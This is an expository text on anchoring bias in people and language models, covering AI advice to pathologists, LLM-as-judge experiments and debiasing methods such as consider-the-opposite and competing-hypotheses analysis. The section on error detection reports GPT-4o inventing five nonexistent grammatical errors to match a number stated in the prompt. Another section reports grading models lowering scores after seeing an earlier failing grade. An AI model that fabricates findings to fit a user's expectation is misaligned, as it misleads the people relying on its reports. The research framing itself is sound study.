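Unlike the options in the trial, which were neither right nor wrong, advice in pathology can be wrong, so researchers can count how often it does harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates in front of them. In each round they judged half of the images under time pressure.

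The AI's estimates improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues call this automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests without checking it. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

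The experts always worked alone first, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers, so some of the 7 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency. The figure should also be weighed against the cases in which good advice corrected a wrong judgment, and there must have been plenty of these, since overall performance improved.

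Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the advice pulled the experts' estimates. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40 per cent, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half way towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure is much like the anchoring index. On average people move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, but general practitioners who estimated cancer risks with an AI moved about 54 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model instead of this ratio and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

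They take the AI's influence as proof of anchoring, which doesn't follow. As they note, it is generally rational to move halfway towards independent advice, and a more accurate adviser deserves more weight. Suppose an expert's errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and the AI's have one of 6. The rule for combining two imperfect measurements gives the advice a weight of 144 ÷ (144 + 36), or 0.8. If hurrying raises the expert's standard deviation to 18 points, the weight rises to 0.9. We would therefore expect a sensible person who knows that a hurried look is less reliable to move further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. Anchoring may also play a part, but the experiment can't show that it does.

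### Telling anchoring from trust

The same problem arises with the emergency doctors who read a triage note, because the note usually gave them useful information. To separate anchoring from trust, researchers have to show people the same number labeled either as coming from the AI or as drawn at random. Any effect of the random number is anchoring. Any additional effect of the AI's number is trust, which researchers can compare with the weight that the AI's past accuracy justifies. Neither the trial nor the pathology experiment tested the same number under both labels.

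That design doesn't suit advice made of arguments, because choosing an argument at random doesn't make it any weaker. A better test would give every analyst the strongest case for each option and randomise which came first. Both groups would see the same arguments, so any difference between their choices would come from the order.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses the two-label design, though on language models, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT. Each model gets a factual question along with a number 1.5 times the true value, or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the number to a random-number generator and the other to a reliable reference source. Because the anchors differ from the truth by a ratio, Jhang's anchoring index uses logarithms:

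index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the truth is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67. A model that answers 110 and 95 has an index of about 0.18. Subtracting the index for the random generator from the index for the reliable source shows how much a number's source affects the model's answers. If the model can already answer correctly without an anchor, it is reasonable for neither source to affect its answers.

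### A number in the prompt

What a user types can anchor a language model's advice. Suppose an analyst mentions her guess of 60 when asking for an estimate. The model would have estimated 40 without her guess, but the guess pulls its estimate a third of the way toward 60, to about 47. If she then averages the two numbers, she gets about 53 instead of 50 because she has counted her own guess twice. The model's answer also looks like stronger support for her guess than it is.

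Anchors can pull the answers of some small language models by about a third of the available range. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine showing an irrelevant number before each of 100 factual questions. The models chose among nine answers, which included the correct one and both anchors. A rough anchoring index is the total shift between high and low anchors divided by the range of the answers. It was about 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and about 0.09 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both in versions trained to follow instructions. Without that training, the indices were about 0.25 and 0.08.

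Anchoring was far stronger in other tests. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the grammatical errors in 123 passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by exactly two, and another understated it by exactly two. The stated numbers therefore differed by four, and the numbers of errors reported by four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. For the two Gemini models, the index was about 0.05 or less. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it was given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and made up five more.

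Yang notes that the models may have been following instructions or copying the number. That seems likely, since "this text has exactly six errors" is closer to an instruction than a hint. The Gemini models weren't necessarily more resistant to anchoring, because they reported too few errors whatever number was in the prompt.

### Reasoning, confidence and several estimates

If anchoring comes from thinking too little, models that reason at length before answering should show less of it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 12,350 calls to seven models from four companies, using 30 management scenarios, five of them on anchoring and the rest on five other biases. Kraishan varied the limit on reasoning from zero to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across all six biases, reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and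 more reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. Anchoring was the only bias that, overall, went in the same direction as in people.

The models didn't use all the reasoning they were allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620, so the results concern fairly short reasoning. One extra instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but with so few scenarios the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

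Other studies conflict on whether more capable models anchor less. According to Jhang's review, larger models and reasoning models showed less anchoring in a test of 11 models on the SynAnchors question set. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. Lou and Sun, however, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told them to ignore the anchor.

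Confidence may explain part of the disagreement. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models that were confident in a wrong answer could resist an anchor, while unconfident models remained susceptible even when they were right. Larger models may be more confident than small ones about general knowledge, and so harder to anchor on factual questions, but no more confident about matters of judgment.

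Asking a person to estimate the same thing twice and averaging the answers can improve accuracy. Jhang tried something similar with models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking for five weighted estimates in a single answer. Of 45 preregistered tests covering several biases, only one showed an effect large enough to matter by Jhang's standard, and that effect was an increase in error. In a later experiment on probability problems, asking for weights as well as several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging reduces errors that differ between estimates, but if an anchor in the prompt raises all five estimates by 10, the average also rises by 10.

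Prompts that warn a model about bias aren't dependable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that such prompts made three models slightly more prone to a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring. Changing the models' internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering, reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent across four groups of biases. But for one model, the steering aimed at judgment biases also lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points.

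### Models that grade other models' work

Companies use language models to grade text, often text that another model wrote. The grading model may see the text's score from an earlier round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the marking guide. Others also described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. They collected 185,271 usable scores.

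| Model | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in the average score was statistically reliable for every model except the last. Larger models were not less affected, since the two that moved most are among the most capable in the table, though all eight are well behind the best models of late 2026. Qwen2.5 7B moved much more than Llama 3.1 8B, as it did in the slot-machine test.

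In a closer look at a few of the models, adding an earlier score made a clear difference, but whether that score was 1 or 3 mattered comparatively little, so the anchoring index might be close to zero. The models seem to have responded mainly to being told that somebody had already failed the text, which isn't quite ordinary anchoring. A human examiner might reasonably do the same, because the prompt presented the score as genuine.

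A second experiment used a company's real classification data, with correct labels supplied by people. When the prompt included an earlier wrong label, the model changed 10 per cent of its correct answers to that label. The earlier label also prevented 48 per cent of the corrections that the model would otherwise have made. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the model to ignore the earlier score reduced the shift in the numerical scores, although the warning improved accuracy on the company's data.

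### What this tells us about people

Anchoring in a language model is not independent evidence for anchoring in people. Models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce a human habit. Their training data may also include descriptions of the wheel of fortune experiment. Models do not copy human judgment in general, though, since in Kraishan's experiment four of the other five biases ran in the opposite direction to people's in all seven models. Relying on projects with simulated participants, such as HumanStudy-Bench, is therefore risky when nobody has checked the findings on people.

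The effect sizes for AI models and people aren't comparable. Kraishan reports a d of 1.89 for anchoring in models, more than twice the 0.825 average for people, but it comes from five scenarios that each model answered ten times in each version. Asking one model a question ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people.

Models have one advantage for research because scientists can look inside them. Owusu and colleagues traced how an anchor changes the score a model gives each possible answer. They found that high and low anchors act through largely the same internal connections, which lie mostly in the later half of the Qwen models and earlier in the Llama ones. Similar behaviour can therefore come from different parts of two systems. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people, but they can't trace the connections.

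Incidental anchors also seem to affect models more than people. In large replications, numbers that people merely saw had almost no effect on their judgments, but the slot machine's number shifted all four models that Owusu and colleagues tested, although the prompt did not require a comparison with it. A person can overlook the number on a football shirt, whereas a model processes everything in its prompt. When someone pastes a long document into an assistant and asks for an estimate, numbers that a human reader would skip may still affect the answer.

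## What weakens an anchor

A remedy for anchoring has to keep people from seeing the number or change what they do after seeing it. The rival accounts of why anchoring happens point to different remedies. If people adjust too little from the anchor, a warning or a prize for accuracy should make them adjust further. If comparing the answer with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, they need to look for facts that don't. If the comparison distorts the answer scale, they need some fixed points on that scale. None of these remedies is meant for someone who hasn't thought of the right explanation at all.

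### Warnings and prizes

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues tested seven warnings on students who said they knew little about the question. The students copied down an "identification number" of about 1,930, said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that, and then estimated how many it listed. The warnings differed in wording and timing, and one group heard, wrongly, that large numbers push estimates down. The 408 students were split into nine groups of about 45.

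| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| Number, before any warning | 745 |
| General warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Same warning, mentioning the identification number | 539 |
| Same warning, after copying the number | 501 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Wilson and colleagues call the warnings unsuccessful because every group that saw the number gave higher estimates than the control group, and no two of those groups differed significantly. That is fair if the aim was to remove the effect, but the estimates of the three groups given a correct early warning were only a little over half as far above the control group's as those of the unwarned students in the second row. With groups of 45, a real reduction of that size could easily go undetected, though a few wild guesses could also have produced the difference.

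The students did act on the warnings, since the false one led to higher estimates than the correct ones. But nobody could tell them how far the number had moved their estimates, so they had to guess how much to correct. They also tended to think the number affected other people more than themselves. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant no influence, they rated its effect on themselves at 5.23 and on others at 5.53. The warnings changed their ratings of others but not of themselves. Students who said the number had not affected them still gave an average estimate of 365, against 219 in the control group.

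Another of the experiments offered dinner for two to the most accurate student. The prize didn't shrink the anchoring effect, though students competing for it thought they were less influenced than other people. With only 58 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Simmons and colleagues later argued that a prize may help only people who know which way to adjust from the anchor.

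In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich proposed that warnings and prizes might still help with some anchors. They thought that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves, such as 32°F for the freezing point of vodka, so they expected both remedies to help with those and not with provided ones. Their two experiments supported this, but the one on warnings had only 48 participants, recruited at a train station near Boston. Smith and Norris repeated it three times with 599 people in all in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (2019). The warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, had no effect in another and reduced it in the third. Röseler and colleagues found no benefit for either kind of anchor, and FORRT's page on the 2006 article lists another failed attempt, from 2021.

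Giving a warning takes little effort and does little harm as long as nobody relies on it. A warning is even less useful against a first idea than against a first number, because it doesn't suggest alternatives. A mechanic who knows that the customer's remark may mislead him still has to think of other causes, such as the starter motor.

### Arguing against the anchor

Selective accessibility predicts that people will judge better if they bring to mind the facts that the anchor has kept out. Consider-the-opposite applies this by having the judge list reasons why the anchor could be wrong. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment. A man brought in a dented ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether it was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell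 for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, depending on the expert, asked whether that was too high or too low, and then asked for the expert's own figure. Before asking half of the experts for their figure, he mentioned that a friend thought the price was wrong and asked what arguments there were against it.

The experts could inspect the car, and 51 of them had more than ten years in the business. Without the extra question, they valued it at 3,563 marks after the high anchor and 2,520 after the low one, an anchoring index of 0.47. With the question, the valuations were 3,130 and 2,783 marks, an index of 0.16.

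*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, an online survey of 1,221 British public managers and employees. Participants set a time limit for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance. The remedy groups first gave two reasons why the anchor was too high or too low.

| Judgment | Gap between high- and low-anchor groups | Gap with consider-the-opposite | Reduction (%) |
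|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car (marks) | 1,043 | 347 | 67 |
| Time limit for emails (days) | 20.0 | 13.8 | 31 |
| Employee's rating (out of 100) | 18.6 | 9.8 | 47 |

The remedy reduced the effect each time but never removed it. The British figures are the better guide to its size, because the car study had only 15 experts in each group. They also show that the remedy can work without anyone there to ask the questions.

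The difficulty is that the question itself gives people information. An expert who hears that a friend thinks 5,000 marks is too high has a second opinion to weigh, and a manager asked why a number is too low may reasonably infer that it is too low. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer considered a related possibility, that a mechanic might not want to insult a customer by disputing a high valuation until the question gave him permission. They replied that the question also weakened the low anchor, where a higher estimate would not insult the customer. But the low-anchor group's estimates moved by only 263 marks, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of that size.

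Their second experiment avoids most of this. They told 31 students that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the anchors, 20 or 80 per cent, for two questions about German politics, such as how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next election. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Estimates are in standard deviations from the average.

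| Arguments listed | After high anchor | After low anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Arguments moved estimates up or down whichever anchor people had seen, and the gap between the anchors didn't change significantly. So arguing against an anchor seems to add a second influence that happens to point the other way, and it can overcorrect. If everybody had argued against their own anchor, the high-anchor group would have ended at −0.26, below the low-anchor group at 0.12. The groups were tiny, but Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also warn that correcting for an influence that isn't there can spoil an accurate judgment.

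Reducing the anchoring effect does not always improve an estimate, and the car study may contain an example. An independent expert had valued the Kadett at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. The experts who heard the high anchor and listed no arguments against it gave a figure inside that range, while those who argued against it gave one below the range. The independent expert may have been too generous, though, since the 60 experts in the study averaged 2,999. Someone who argues against a relevant number, such as an employee's rating from last year, may also discard information.

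Asking people for more reasons against an answer doesn't necessarily help. In research on hindsight bias, listing two reasons reduced the bias but listing ten didn't, probably because people who struggle to think of a tenth reason conclude that the original answer was right. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to ask for two reasons after six trial interviews in which people were slow to think of a third.

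In bargaining, the same remedy takes a little preparation. In *First offers as anchors*, thinking about the opponent's alternatives, the worst price the opponent would accept, or one's own target cancelled the advantage of a first offer. A target is a competing number that a buyer can write down before the talks begin. *Choosing not to get anchored* (2024) reports that reminding negotiators of the idea of choice led them to think of more counteroffers, which also reduced anchoring. The effect was weaker when another task occupied their attention, so this remedy may fail in a tense negotiation. It applies when people know which way to adjust, as a buyer facing a high price does.

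Scale distortion suggests a different fix. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, asked 388 people to estimate, for example, a donkey's weight after a fox's or an elephant's. The first animal pulled the estimate by about 0.25 standard deviations in total. The pull fell to 0.04 among participants who first estimated both the fox and the elephant and imagined the two weights on a scale. Because this method gives everyone both a high and a low number, the effects of the two may cancel out. The experiment also left out the usual question of whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, so the fix is untested on ordinary anchoring.

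### What experts know

Without the remedy, the car experts' index was 0.47, almost the same as the 0.49 for Northcraft and Neale's estate agents. Both groups knew their trade but not the value of the particular car or house, and an anchor influences whatever people are still unsure about.

Knowledge weakens an anchor when it includes the answer or something close to it. In the first of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, 116 students estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, most of them after drawing the number 1,930 from a bag. The draw raised estimates only among students who rated their knowledge as low. The others' estimates were fairly close to the correct figure, which was 159 at the time. The rule for combining two imperfect measurements leads to the same conclusion. Someone who should move halfway towards an outside number would need to move only a fifth of the way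 if her own typical error were half as large. An expert whose idea of the answer was no more precise than a layman's would be pulled just as far, however experienced he was.

Expertise may even make it harder to give up a first idea. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst and teacher, made this case in an essay that James Bruce (2016) reprints in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the agency's specialists believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had rebuilt its air force, and Egyptian deception encouraged this belief. Their supervisor later recalled that they had decided to wait for a certain sign before sounding the alarm. When it came, they waited for another, then a third, and by then the war had begun. A worried official responsible for warnings gathered the specialists twice, but deferred to them both times because they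 knew the region and he didn't. Another analyst said that the more expertise his colleagues had, the longer they took to see what was happening in Eastern Europe in 1989.

Davis picked these cases because the experts had failed, and he accepts that experts' picture of a country is usually right. Nobody counted the times a worried generalist was wrong and the specialists were right to overrule him. In the chess experiments, by contrast, only the strongest players always escaped the familiar checkmate. But a Grand Master could find a better move on the board, while an analyst in 1973 had to decide whether the old pattern still held. Davis also thought that forewarning couldn't protect even veteran analysts from such biases, and he cited an observer who had compared the biases to optical illusions, which people still see after being told about them.

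### Judging before the anchor arrives

Whichever account is right, a number can't affect a judgment that people have already written down. Forensic science has taken this idea further than most fields, after some embarrassing errors. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had started to see features in the blurred print because they had seen them in Mayfield's prints.

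Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) used the case in an experiment with five fingerprint experts. A colleague showed each expert a pair of prints that he had declared a match years earlier, but said they were the prints wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the match. The experiment shows that context can matter but not how often, because it had only five participants and experts sometimes reverse their earlier decisions even without a misleading story.

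Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, sets the order in which a forensic examiner sees the evidence. She first studies only the mark from the crime scene, and records its features and how confident she is in them. She sees the suspect's print only after that. She may then revise her first reading within limits, but she has to record any change. She never learns facts that have no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession.

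Writing down a reading of the mark before seeing the suspect's print keeps the print from influencing that reading and leaves a record that a court can check. A second person has to hold back the file, and someone has to decide which facts the examiner needs, such as the surface the mark came from. The evidence that context sways examiners is stronger than the evidence that this sequence prevents mistakes.

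The same order would suit other work. A doctor could list possible causes before reading the triage note, at least when the patient can wait, and a mechanic could do so before asking the customer's opinion. Because they make the list before hearing a suggestion, this is one of the few remedies that can protect the range of explanations people consider as well as their numerical estimates.

Committing to an answer first doesn't make people immune to later anchors, though. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. Immunity wouldn't always be desirable, either. Suppose a pathologist has a typical error of 12 points and an AI system has one of 6. If she gives the AI's advice its proper weight of 0.8, her final error is about 5.4 points. If she gives it the usual weight of 0.3, her error is about 8.6, which is worse than if she had copied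 the AI. Her first estimate is useful mainly because it lets her see how far she moved and ask whether the advice justified it.

### Listing the alternatives

Heuer, whose work on deception explains why analysts cling to what they expect, also designed a procedure for them, the analysis of competing hypotheses. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) sets it out in eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
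2. List the important evidence and assumptions, including things you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is by trying to disprove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
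7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

Here is the table for a car that won't start:

| Evidence | Flat battery | Broken starter motor | No fuel reaching engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer blames the battery | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The car is ten years old | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The engine doesn't turn at all | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
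| The headlights are bright | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |

A mechanic who first suspects the battery and reads down its column finds three facts that support it. When he reads across the rows, he sees that two of those facts fit every hypothesis, so he drops them. The starter motor is then the only hypothesis with no evidence against it. This procedure applies a form of consider-the-opposite to every hypothesis, including the first.

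Counting the findings that don't fit each fault can still mislead a mechanic. Suppose that flat batteries are five times as common as broken starter motors, and that the headlights stay bright in 20 per cent of cases with a flat battery and 95 per cent of cases with a broken starter. If the headlights are bright, Bayes' rule gives odds of battery to starter of 5 × 0.20 to 0.95, or 1 to 0.95, so the battery is still slightly more likely. The mechanic could add the frequency of each fault as another row, but marking it only "fits" or "doesn't fit" would lose most of that information.

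Controlled tests give the procedure little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the procedure may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Christopher Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2020) found that it didn't improve accuracy and made people's probabilities less consistent with one another.

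Those experiments supplied the hypotheses, so they tested how well people weigh hypotheses, not whether the procedure helps people come up with them. The first step is to list every hypothesis, but the procedure gives little help with this. If nobody thinks of the immobiliser, it won't be in the table, and the mechanic may be as badly off as the students with the shortened fault tree. He might suspect a missing hypothesis if the evidence counted against every one he had listed, but here nothing counts against the starter motor.

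Statistical averaging has done better than the procedure. For the same kind of task, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combined several analysts' answers, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Combining answers takes more analysts, and it can't remove an anchor that all of them have seen.

Combining several people's lists of hypotheses could help find explanations that one person would miss. Suppose each analyst has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the right explanation. If five of them make their lists separately, the chance that at least one list contains it is 83 per cent. If they all start from the same briefing and follow its first idea, the chance could be little better than 30 per cent. Making separate lists takes five people's time instead of one's, and someone still has to take seriously an explanation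 that may be on only one list.
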